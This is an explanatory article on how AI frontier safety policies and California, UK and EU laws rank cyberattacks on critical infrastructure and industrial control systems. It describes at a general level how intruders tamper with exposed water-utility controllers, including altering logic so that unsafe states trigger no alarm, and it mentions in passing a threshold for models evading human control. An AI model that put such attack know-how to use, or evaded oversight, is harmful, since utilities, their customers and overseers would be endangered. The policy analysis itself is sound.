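# Critical infrastructure and industrial control systems as a severity tier in AI cyber hazard definitions

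## Industrial control systems, critical infrastructure and hazard tiers

An industrial control system (ICS) is a set of computers, sensors and motors that runs a physical process. It opens valves at a refinery, trips breakers on a power grid or doses chlorine into drinking water. Critical infrastructure is a legal category for services, such as electricity and water, whose loss would seriously damage the country. Since 2023 AI companies, and more recently legislators, have published definitions of which AI model abilities count as dangerous. Most of these hazard definitions cover hacking. Some single out attacks on critical infrastructure, and others don't specify a target.

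### From the billing office to the pump

A town's waterworks uses ordinary information technology (IT) to send bills, pay staff and answer email, and operational technology (OT) to control the pumps and valves that move and treat the water. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published by the US standards agency NIST in September 2023, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices that do. Industrial control systems are the main kind, but NIST also counts a building's heating controls and badge readers as OT.

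A cyberattack on a utility can disrupt its business systems without affecting its physical operations. In October 2024, American Water, the largest regulated water and wastewater utility in the United States, detected intruders and shut down some of its systems. The company, which serves more than 14 million people, paused billing but kept supplying water, according to ABC News' *American Water cyberattack renews focus on protecting critical infrastructure*. A week after discovering the intrusion, American Water (2024) said it had no indication that the incident had affected its water or wastewater facilities.

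NIST recommends separate networks for the office and the plant, because the office needs email and internet access and the plant should have neither. Where data has to cross between them, NIST advises a "demilitarised zone", a small buffer network with firewalls that keeps traffic from passing straight through. It also advises separate log-ins, so that a password stolen in the office does not give access to the plant's systems. Engineers often use the Purdue model to arrange a site's systems in levels, with business systems at the top, supervisory computers below them, and controllers and machinery at the bottom.

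In practice, the office and control networks are not fully separated, because managers want production figures, technicians want to log in from home, and one shared network costs less than two. Some plants also connect a controller directly to the internet, so an attacker can reach it without going through the office network or any of the layers beneath it.

The SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system is inside the boundary. A few operators use this software to monitor and control equipment at many sites. In one layout that NIST describes, a control server polls each remote site over radio or a wide area network at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. The server can also send new set points, the target values the equipment should hold. Operators work through a screen called a human-machine interface. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns on its *Cybersecurity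 Assessments* page that unauthorised remote users of these screens could view and adjust settings in real time and disrupt treatment.

A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer on site, controls the pump. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its work as a continuously repeating scan in which the PLC reads its sensors, evaluates its control logic using stored values and the operator's settings, and sends commands to the actuators. The process responds, and the response becomes the input to the next scan. For chlorine, a probe might measure the amount left in the treated water, and the PLC would compare the reading with the set point and speed up or slow down the feed pump.

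This loop makes sabotage harder than it looks. Zhou and colleagues tested AI agents on real controllers and designed the study around the difference between a PLC accepting a command and the process changing. A command may alter a value that the control logic never uses, or one that the logic overwrites on a later scan. It may also take effect but produce a change too small or too brief to matter.

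Some processes also have a safety instrumented system, which can override the controller. It has its own sensors, logic and shut-off devices, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. According to NIST, these systems are typically found in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. Designers traditionally kept them physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls so that a failure in one would not disable the other. Some newer products combine the two.

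A waterworks may rely on simple electrical protections. The New Hampshire Administrative Code's *Safety Criteria for Chemical Additive(s) Proposal* (2014) requires treatment systems that add a chemical continuously to have at least two safeguards against overfeeding. One acceptable method is to wire the chemical feed pump into the main water pump's electrical circuit, so that dosing stops when the water stops. Another is an analyser that continuously measures the chemical level and can disconnect the feed pump. An intruder who has taken over the programmable logic controller (PLC) cannot change the wiring through software, but the wiring does not stop the feed pump from running too fast while water flows. The analyser covers that case, provided its cut-off does not depend on the compromised PLC.

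Attacks of this severity hit American water utilities in the summer of 2026. By 30 July, the date of the FBI and EPA's warning, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. Intruders had reached controllers exposed to the internet and changed their addresses and passwords. Operators could no longer monitor their equipment, and in some cases could no longer control it. The reported effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The severity depended on whether the affected controller only monitored equipment or controlled it, and on whether staff could run the site by hand.

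In Minnesota alone, the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reported disrupted controls at water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 communities. State officials said drinking water quality had not suffered, according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattacks Target Water Systems in Multiple States* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted an emailed account of boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Both accounts could be true if utilities issued the notices as a precaution after losing water pressure.

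Specialists worry more about tampering that is harder to notice. The Inquirer also cited a 22 July advisory from the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which reported that Iranian hackers had altered PLC logic in a way that let systems enter unsafe conditions without alerting anyone. A similar change to chlorine controls would let the dose rise while the screen looked normal.

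### Why plants put safety first and keep old machines

For office systems, where the main concern is protecting data, NIST puts confidentiality and integrity first. For operational technology (OT), it ranks integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, and safety above all three, because a plant's first priority is human safety and its second is the process. For example, a false water tower reading or a pump that an operator cannot start is a much more serious problem than a thief learning the tower's level.

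Ordinary security practices therefore work badly in industrial control systems. Restarting a frozen computer is routine in an office but may be unacceptable in a process that runs day and night. Locking an account after several wrong passwords makes sense for payroll, but in a control room it could shut out an operator trying to close a valve in an emergency. NIST wants access controls that are strict without getting in the operator's way. Its rule for conflicts between security and safety is that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

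The same priorities keep old equipment in service. NIST puts the life of office IT components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. Owners have paid for years of reliability and safety testing, and replacing everything at once is sometimes neither affordable nor technically possible. Updates are slow because the vendor and the owner must both test a security patch, the owner may have to revalidate the system afterwards, and the outage must be planned days or weeks ahead. Some plants run operating systems that the vendor no longer supports, on hardware that may lack encryption, error logs or even password protection. The FBI and EPA note that hackers routinely target end-of-life devices because they no longer receive patches.

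So a flaw that an office fixes within a week can stay open in a plant for years. Plants can, however, turn off the automation and run manually, which few offices can do. NIST advises designing systems to step down in stages from full automation to manual operation, and the FBI and EPA urge utilities to practise running manually. This requires enough staff to visit the pumps.

### What makes infrastructure critical

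The term OT classifies a computer by what it does, while "critical infrastructure" classifies a service by how a government thinks its failure would affect the public. The exact wording of the second definition differs from law to law. In the United States, CISA identifies sixteen critical sectors, including dams and financial services.

Some critical infrastructure makes little use of industrial control systems, and some sites that rely on them are not critical. Finance is one of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors on the US list, yet a bank has little operational technology beyond its air conditioning and door locks. A brewery uses programmable logic controllers (PLCs) to run its tanks and bottling line, and these may be the same models that attackers hit at the water utilities. WaterTechOnline's *FBI issues water infrastructure cyber-attack warning* (2026) noted that these PLCs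 are common in food and beverage facilities, chemical plants, and oil and gas. Few people would consider the loss of one brand of beer for a week a national emergency. But food and agriculture is also on the list, so a loosely drafted rule could cover the brewery. Much depends on how a law defines which sites within a sector it covers.

Governments have good reason to consider whole systems, since one failure can set off others. NIST describes a case in which a communications network fails and power grid operators lose their view of the grid. A large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The imbalance grows into a wide blackout that also shuts down water treatment and pipelines.

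NIST, citing CISA's guidance, tells organisations that both their IT and their OT may fall within the critical sectors. On that reading, the American Water incident of 2024 and the controller tampering of 2026 were both attacks on critical infrastructure, although the first delayed billing and the second caused floods.

### How an AI hazard definition works

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the safety policies of twelve companies and is the most convenient collection of hazard definitions. The policies differ a good deal, but most have the same basic structure.

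A policy begins with risk domains, which are broad fields of harm such as biological weapons, cyberattack or the automation of AI research. Within each domain, the company works out threat models, which are plausible ways the AI system could lead to a catastrophe. From these it derives a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before the risk counts as severe. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies.

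Many thresholds are based on uplift, the difference a model makes to what someone could achieve without it. For the term to be meaningful, a company has to specify whose ability it is measuring, at what task, and against what baseline. In Amazon's cyber threshold, the person is moderately skilled, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. The task is to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, and the baseline is publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the model with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays the same as tools improve.

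Some thresholds concern what a model can do without human help. A model crosses OpenAI's top cyber threshold if, given tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) for many hardened real-world critical systems with no human intervention. Amazon and OpenAI both emphasize new flaws in their thresholds. That emphasis may suit a well-maintained office network better than a pumping station with a ten-year-old controller, which an attacker could compromise through an old flaw or just an open connection.

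OpenAI has two tiers. "High" covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers those that open a qualitatively new one. Microsoft has four, from low to critical. Its second-highest tier for cyber covers meaningful help for a low-to-medium-skilled attacker in highly disruptive or destructive attacks, "including on critical infrastructure". The top tier omits that phrase and depends on the attacker's skill and how well defended the target is.

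A tier matters because of the duties it triggers. When an OpenAI model reaches High, the company must have safeguards in place before release and appropriate security controls during development. At Critical, it needs the safeguards during development as well, even if it never plans to release the model. Meta commits to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. The wording of the tier definitions is therefore important, because moving a capability up one tier can bring the obligations forward by months and make them far more expensive.

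Public rules use the same elements. Measure 4.1 of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for signatories to define measurable tiers by model capabilities. They may add other metrics, such as risk estimates, and must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to describe their thresholds, but it defines catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident of certain listed kinds, either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property loss.

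### The same flaw on two machines

Suppose a waterworks runs the same operating system on its payroll server and on the operator's computer at its chlorine-dosing station. This is common because plants have steadily adopted industry-standard computers and software. An AI model finds a flaw in that system and writes a working exploit for it.

An intruder on the payroll server can read salaries and bank details or lock the files. Staff get paid late, but the IT department restores a backup and installs the patch within days.

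At the dosing station, the same exploit gives the intruder access to the operator's screen and perhaps to the chlorine set point. The patch may have to wait for a planned outage. The intruder may achieve nothing because they don't understand the process. If they do change the dose, staff may notice and switch to manual control, or the analyser may shut off the feed pump. If neither happens, the town may drink wrongly chlorinated water.

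The model did identical work in both cases up to the moment of entry. Ranking the attacks by that work puts them in the same tier, while ranking them by target puts the one on the dosing station higher. Whoever writes the definition has to choose between these rankings in advance, without knowing whether the analyser would have worked.

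## Severity defined by the target attacked

Target-based severity ranks a cyber hazard by what the attack hits. A rule is target-based if its severity rating changes when the target changes but the method and damage stay the same. One example is a rule that ranks an intrusion into a chlorine-dosing station above one into a payroll server before anyone knows what the intruder did on either machine.

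Some of these rules raise the penalty based on the kind of victim alone, while others also require a certain amount of damage. Drafters also have to decide what they mean by a target, because an intruder can disrupt a public service without breaking into the computers that run it, as when ransomware in a billing office stops a pipeline.

### California's infrastructure clause

California legislators spent much of 2024 rewriting one clause of this kind. State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have barred developers from releasing very large AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of certain harms, so the list of harms helped determine which models they could release.

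The 20 March version of California's SB 1047, as summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), already listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among its harms. Under the 8 April version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to enable a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. One listed harm was at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in a single incident or several related ones. The list also included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, $500 million of damage by a model committing crimes autonomously, and other threats of comparable severity.

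The April clause measured harm only in dollars. An attack that cut power to several hospitals and killed hundreds of patients, but broke little equipment, might not have reached the $500 million threshold. A regulator would then have had to treat it as a threat of "comparable severity". The clause was unchanged in the California Legislature's text of 5 June.

*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed amendments that added mass casualties as an alternative to the bill's $500 million damage threshold. The amendments also replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" throughout. The committee said this would make the bill clearer, since the bill had switched between the two terms and defined critical harm only by referring back to hazardous capability. The new wording also made the definition describe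 an outcome rather than a property of the model. That suits a test based on targets, because a model has no target until someone uses it to attack one.

The committee also narrowed an exemption. It noted that the phrase "significantly more difficult" would have exempted a developer whose autonomous robot stabbed people, because the developer could have used a knife instead. The replacement exempted only harms from information already publicly accessible.

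The infrastructure clause was longer again when the California Legislature passed the bill on 28 and 29 August. It now covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "by a model conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" one or more such attacks. Under the spring text, it had been enough that somebody could use the model to enable the damage.

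That sentence uses "critical infrastructure" twice, once for the attack that did the damage and once for the attack that the model carried out or explained. The distinction matters for the waterworks with the same operating system on two machines. Suppose a model writes an exploit for that system at the request of somebody who never mentions water, and someone later uses it to break into the dosing station. The damage came from an attack on infrastructure, but it is much less clear that the model gave precise instructions for such an attack, and a developer would certainly have argued that it did not.

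The definition of critical infrastructure stayed the same from April to August. It covered any asset, system or network, physical or virtual, whose destruction or disabling would have "a debilitating effect" on safety, public health, or physical or economic security "in the state". It had no list of sectors and no minimum size. The phrase "in the state" could mean somewhere in California, in which case a village waterworks qualifies because losing it would be debilitating for the village, or it could mean California as a whole, in which case only the large systems qualify.

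The final bill mentioned infrastructure in two other places. A developer had to consider whether shutting down its own model could disrupt critical infrastructure, since operators might have come to depend on the model. One of the nine seats on a new Board of Frontier Models was for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The board in the June draft had five members and no such seat.

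The public saw the clause as close to the bill's main purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) described the bill as requiring guardrails against the use of AI for "cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power plants".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the part of his message that legislators later quoted, he accepted the need for safety protocols but objected to a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". That objection concerns evidence and does not address whether infrastructure such as power plants deserves special mention.

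### A carmaker and a village

The clause required an attack both to hit the right kind of target and to do enough damage. Two invented cases show what the target requirement added. In the first, criminals follow a model's precise instructions and shut down a carmaker for weeks, at a cost of $600 million. In the second, they use the same help to knock out a village water supply. Repairs, bottled water and overtime cost $200,000, and nobody is hurt.

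The village waterworks may well be critical infrastructure, but $200,000 in damage is far below the $500 million threshold. The clause set no lower threshold for infrastructure, so an attack on a water supply qualified only if it caused that much damage or mass casualties.

The attack on the carmaker did enough damage, but it probably doesn't meet the definition because the target has to be critical infrastructure. A car factory could qualify if its loss would debilitate the state's economic security, but a bad month at one firm seems unlikely to do that.

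However, the bill also covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused by a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. That clause did not require the target to be critical infrastructure, so the bill would have applied to the attack on the carmaker if the model had acted largely by itself.

The bill also had a catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. A state lawyer would argue that a $600 million harm qualifies because it exceeds $500 million. The developer's lawyer would answer that this reading makes the words "on critical infrastructure" pointless, and that courts avoid readings that leave part of a statute with no effect. The developer's argument looks stronger to me on the text, but the bill was vetoed, so no court considered it.

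In practice, the target condition's only effect was to exclude human-directed attacks that did enormous damage to something other than infrastructure. It dropped an attack on a factory from the list rather than ranking it below an equally costly attack on a water supply.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which narrowed the infrastructure cases it covered. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an undated and unsigned guide to the bill, predicted that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. At plants with old equipment or exposed controllers, attackers might often have been able to do so.

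### How SB 53 dropped the condition

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) described the bill's main duties as disclosure, reporting and transparency. The law has no infrastructure condition.

By July, the definition no longer required an attack on critical infrastructure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) summarised that version as listing, among a model's dangerous capabilities, the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no limit on the target. Infrastructure was still part of the case for the bill, and the same analysis gave power grids as an example of what attackers might hit with AI's help.

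In September the drafters merged "dangerous capability" into the definition of catastrophic risk and added a different condition. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a cyberattack counts toward catastrophic risk only if the model engages in it "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and the incident meets the law's casualty or property threshold.

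The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, attributed the bill's narrowing since July to opposition concerns and listed the changes, but gave no reason for dropping infrastructure. By then the bill no longer had an infrastructure condition. The drafters may have thought that a high damage threshold made the condition unnecessary, but that is a guess.

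SB 53 treats a carmaker and a power grid alike, so it covers more targets than SB 1047's infrastructure clause, but it is narrower about who carries out the attack. If a criminal gang blacks out a city by following a model's step-by-step instructions, people are supervising throughout, so SB 53's cyberattack wording does not seem to apply. SB 1047 would have covered that blackout if it did enough damage.

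The final SB 53 also refers to a single incident, whereas SB 1047 allowed for a "series of cyberattacks" and the July draft of SB 53 for a "scheme, or course of conduct". The 2026 attacks on American water utilities were spread over many small systems in at least seven states. A campaign like that could do great damage in total while each break-in, taken as its own incident, stayed far below the threshold.

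The kind of loss the bill counted also changed, from damage to "rights in money or property" in July to damage to, or loss of, property in September. Three days without drinking water would seriously harm a town's residents, but most of that harm would not be loss of property.

### Older rules about targets

Criminal law had already dealt with this problem in 2015, when the UK Parliament added section 3ZA to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The offence requires an unauthorised act on a computer that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The offender must know the act is unauthorised and must intend the damage or be reckless about it.

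The section defines damage to human welfare as death, illness or injury, or disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel, to communications, to transport or to health services. The definition applies whichever computer the attacker touched, and whether the act caused the damage directly or indirectly. It therefore treats a hacker who stops a town's water by locking office files the same as one who stops the pumps.

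Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, the ordinary offence of impairing a computer carries up to 10 years in prison. Section 3ZA, which covers serious damage such as the loss of essential services, carries up to 14 years, or life if the act causes or significantly risks death, serious illness or injury, or serious damage to national security. British law therefore treats the loss of an essential service as more serious than ordinary computer damage, and physical harm to people or serious damage to national security as more serious than both.

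The European Union's Directive 2013/40, on attacks against information systems, makes the target one ground for a higher maximum sentence. Article 9 requires member states to set a maximum of at least two years in prison for the basic offences, except in minor cases. For interfering with systems or data, the maximum must be at least five years if a criminal organisation is behind the attack, if it causes serious damage, or if it hits a critical infrastructure information system. The higher maximum therefore applies to interference with critical infrastructure even when the damage is not serious. It does not apply to illegal access alone, which is a separate offence.

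The definition of critical infrastructure still includes part of the damage test, because it depends on how much harm losing the asset could cause. The directive's preamble describes critical infrastructure as assets, such as power plants and transport networks, that are essential to vital functions and whose disruption would have a significant impact in a member state. SB 1047 defined it similarly but also set a threshold for the damage the attack actually caused.

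The two European approaches lead to different results for an incident like the one at American Water, where the company paused billing but kept supplying water. Under British law, a prosecutor would have to show a significant risk of disruption to the water supply, or another kind of serious damage. Under the directive, a prosecutor could argue that the utility's own network was a critical infrastructure system and that interfering with it was enough.

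The United States ranks cyber incidents to decide how the federal government responds. Its cyber incident severity schema, published with President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 41 in July 2016, runs from level 0 to level 5. Most levels depend on an incident's likely effect on interests such as public health and safety, national security and the economy. Only level 5 mentions infrastructure by name. It covers imminent threats to the stability of the government, to American lives or to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, a category that would not include one village's water supply.

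The directive does consider the target elsewhere. Incidents at Level 3 and above count as significant. A federal coordination group must form when a significant incident affects an infrastructure owner whose systems the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as ones where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects.

A 2015 United Nations norm relies most heavily on the target. A group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches their international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The norm sets no minimum level of damage. It is voluntary and does not apply to criminal groups.

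A bright line based on the target makes sense between governments. They spy on each other constantly and would never agree on a dollar threshold for damage, but they can agree on whether a target is a power station. The July 2026 advisory describes Iranian hackers altering controller logic. If a government was behind this, it is the sort of conduct the norm is meant to rule out.

The table applies each rule to the carmaker and village attacks, assuming that people direct both with a model's help and, for the UN norm, that a state is responsible for them.

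| Rule | What makes an attack severe | Carmaker, $600 million | Village water, $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, infrastructure clause | Infrastructure target, plus mass casualties or $500 million | Probably not: wrong target | No: too little damage |
| SB 53 | Large loss caused by an unsupervised model | No | No |
| UK section 3ZA | Serious damage to welfare, environment, economy or national security | Possibly, through the economy | Possibly, through the water supply |
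| EU Directive, Article 9 | Serious damage, or an infrastructure system | Yes, through serious damage | Depends on whether the waterworks counts as critical |
| US severity schema | Likely effect on the country | Probably significant | Depends on the effect on health |
| UN norm | Infrastructure target | No | Yes, if the waterworks counts as critical |

The British entry for the carmaker is more plausible than it looks. Section 3ZA counts any part or region of a country as a country, so serious damage to the economy of one car-making region could be enough.

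### Are some targets worse at equal damage?

The attacks on the carmaker and the village differ in both target and cost, so comparing them does not show whether the target matters by itself. To isolate the target's effect, we can assume that each attack costs $5 million.

The usual argument for treating the water attack as worse starts with the harm that the $5 million leaves out. Because water is cheap, a utility's lost sales for the week understate the harm to its customers, who would pay far more than their normal bill to avoid going without. Someone waiting for a new car can keep driving the old one or buy from a competitor, and the carmaker may make up some of the lost production later. A household usually can't switch, because it has only one water supplier.

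Another argument for defining severity by target is that the damage an attack causes depends partly on luck. If the analyser at the dosing station works, the only recorded damage is an afternoon of a technician's time, but with a faulty analyser the same attack could have poisoned people. Two attacks with the same recorded losses can therefore have very different worst cases. Failures also spread to other services, as when a loss of water pressure affects fire hydrants and hospitals.

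A sceptic can accept all of this and still reject the target label. The arguments show that the dollar figure is a bad measure of harm, so the remedy is a better measure. It would include the number of households without water, how long they went without and the chance that somebody would die. Adding a penalty because the victim was a waterworks would then count the same harm twice. Section 3ZA comes close to this approach, since it names the services people lose and covers serious risk as well as actual damage, without classifying the victim.

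In principle, an attack's severity should depend on the harm it causes rather than on the type of target. The case for classifying by target is practical, and it is stronger for AI rules than for criminal law. A court sentencing a hacker knows how long the water was off, but a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't, because the attack hasn't happened. People can at least recognise a category such as "waterworks" in advance.

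Defining severity by target works only as well as the type of target predicts harm, and in the water incidents it was a poor predictor. American Water only paused its billing, while some of the small water utilities attacked in 2026 had floods. A rule that considers only whether the target is a water utility misses this difference and the differences among the 2026 victims.

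## Severity defined by what the model can do

A capability-based definition rates a cyber hazard by the model's skill, regardless of the target. A model that writes an exploit for a waterworks' computers gets the same rating whether the exploit is used against the payroll server or the chlorine-dosing station. It gets a higher rating if it can break into better-defended machines. Most large AI companies write their cyber thresholds roughly this way, although several also put conditions on the target.

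### Why developers rank skill

Different kinds of organizations run the same software. When the security firm Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model found a flaw in a widely deployed open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran code on the server. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it reproduced the flaw in several release lines, including the newest. Such a database could hold a hotel's bookings or a water utility's maintenance records.

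A target-based rule has no good way to rate an exploit that has no victim yet. If raters wait for a victim, the developer gets no rating before release. If they assume the worst possible victim, nearly every exploit for common software goes into the top tier, because some plant somewhere runs the software.

Developers also need thresholds they can test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, compares four kinds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026). A limit on the computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more danger. A limit on risk itself addresses the right thing, but developers struggle to estimate the likelihood and size of harms that haven't happened. A threshold based on outcomes depends on how much the model would contribute to a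 particular attack, which requires realistic scenarios that are hard to write and harder to test. Capability thresholds are a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to measure than risk. The Forum found that they were the most common kind in its members' cyber policies.

An attacker picks a target only after the model is released. The developer may then learn something about the target, because users sometimes reveal what they are attacking. The Forum notes that filters for malicious requests often need context such as who is asking and the type of target. A developer can therefore leave the target out when it rates a model and still consider it later when deciding which requests to block.

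One problem with capability scores is that they go out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped using its in-house exercises of this type because its models had become too good at them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

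Testers can measure hacking skill only against a specific target, such as a browser, a server or a pump controller, and the model's rating depends partly on which one they choose. If a definition leaves out the target, the test plan has to specify one, and far fewer people read the test plan.

### The wording of the company policies

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI was still applying the framework's cyber thresholds in September 2026, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that it was preparing another version. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind, reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The Anthropic and Meta wording below is what the Forum recorded as of January 2026, but Anthropic rewrote its policy the following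 month.

| Policy | What the model must be able to do | Words about the target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | "reasonably hardened targets", for whole operations only |
| OpenAI, Critical | Build working zero-day exploits of every severity without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | "many hardened real-world critical systems", or "hardened targets" |
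| Google, single cyber level | Give "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| Anthropic | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | None |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Compromise a whole environment automatically | "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | "current popular, security-best practices software" |

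Meta also has a third cyber outcome, widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams.

None of these thresholds contains the phrase "critical infrastructure". Of the six companies in the Forum's comparison, only Microsoft uses it. The phrase appears in the second-highest tier as an example of a destructive attack, not as a requirement.

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, in 2024, also used attacks on national infrastructure as an example of a severe attack. By January 2026 the cyber level had its current wording, which gives no example, and version 3.1 kept that wording. An example doesn't limit a threshold, so removing it may not have changed which models qualify. But evaluators could use the example to understand what sort of attack to consider, and the current wording leaves that to Google's internal threat scenarios.

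Google first identifies the main foreseeable scenarios in which a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to carry out one of them. Its evaluators base "early warning" tests on the same scenarios. A power-grid scenario could therefore shape the threshold without appearing in it, and outsiders can't tell from the framework whether Google wrote one.

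Google's framework has only one cyber level. In April 2026 Google added a lower type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harms that are significant but not severe. It created one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for the risk that a model evades human control, but none for cyber. A model that made it easy to cut off a small town's water could lead to the kind of harm that a lower cyber level would cover.

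Google doesn't ask for stronger protection against theft of a model that reaches the cyber level because it expects that automated cyber-defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a leak. This is reasonable for browsers and cloud services, which update themselves, but much less reasonable for industrial plants, which have old equipment and are slow to patch it. The recommended security level therefore depends on an assumption about the targets, even though the threshold doesn't mention any.

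The Forum labels Meta's thresholds "outcome" and everyone else's "capability", but the labels don't fit the text especially well. One of Meta's thresholds is finding and exploiting zero-days before defenders can patch them, which is something a model does. Google's threshold, which the Forum calls a capability, depends on the amount of expected harm. Readers therefore have to check the wording of each threshold to tell whether a policy ranks skill or consequences.

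### "Critical", "hardened" and "industrial"

Where these policies limit the kind of target, they mostly do so with an adjective. The clearest case is OpenAI's top tier, which requires exploits that work in "critical systems" but doesn't explain what makes a system critical. A lawyer who works with infrastructure rules would think of power stations and water utilities, which would give the tier a target condition much like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047. A security engineer might think of operating systems, browsers and the software that runs data centres, because so much else depends on them. The tier would then measure skill at exploiting widely used software.

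OpenAI's explanation of the tier supports the first reading more than the tier's tests do. Next to the threshold, the company describes the danger as catastrophe from "hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure". The argument is that a model able to exploit all software could also exploit the software in a factory or a weapons system. Industrial systems are part of the reason for the tier, but a model can reach it without attacking one.

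OpenAI's definition of severe harm also covers infrastructure indirectly. The harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Hackers would find it very hard to kill thousands of people without affecting physical systems such as hospitals, water or power, but they could do the economic damage through office computers alone if the attack spread widely enough. This threshold is far higher than the one in California's SB 53, so a disaster at one city's waterworks could be catastrophic under state law without being severe harm under OpenAI's definition.

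"Hardened" is also a condition on the target, but it concerns the target's defences rather than its importance. It usually means the owner has patched the system, switched off what it doesn't need and added protections against intruders. The Forum found that several policies require a model to beat well-protected targets, using terms such as "patched", "hardened" or "state of the art", and that developers agree little on what counts as best practice.

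The "hardened" condition is a reasonable measure of skill, because a model that can break into a well-defended machine can usually break into a neglected one as well. But it can rank harms in the wrong order. In the summer of 2026, intruders tampered with controllers at American water utilities that were open to the internet, and some of those utilities had floods. Attacking such a controller takes little of the skill that "hardened" tests for. A bank's servers might be far harder to break into and much less dangerous to lose.

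OpenAI uses the same wording for its safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) says they must stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. Read literally, this requirement excludes an attack on an old, unpatched controller through a known flaw. OpenAI's High tier should cover some of this gap because its wording on useful flaws does not require a hardened target, and the model may well refuse such requests anyway. But a company that designs its protections around the top threshold will tend to check the cases described in that threshold.

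In the Frontier Model Forum's reports, infrastructure is part of the stated concern but not of the threshold. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) introduced advanced cyber threats as a domain in which "AI could lower barriers to conducting attacks against critical infrastructure". It then recommended thresholds based on "enabling capabilities", meaning abilities that could lead to extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards.

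Developers typically start from the worst outcomes, according to the February 2026 report, whose first example is a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. They work backwards to find where an attacker would get stuck, then test whether the model removes that obstacle. The report then lists five abilities that may indicate a model has crossed a threshold: planning attacks, discovering new exploits, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously.

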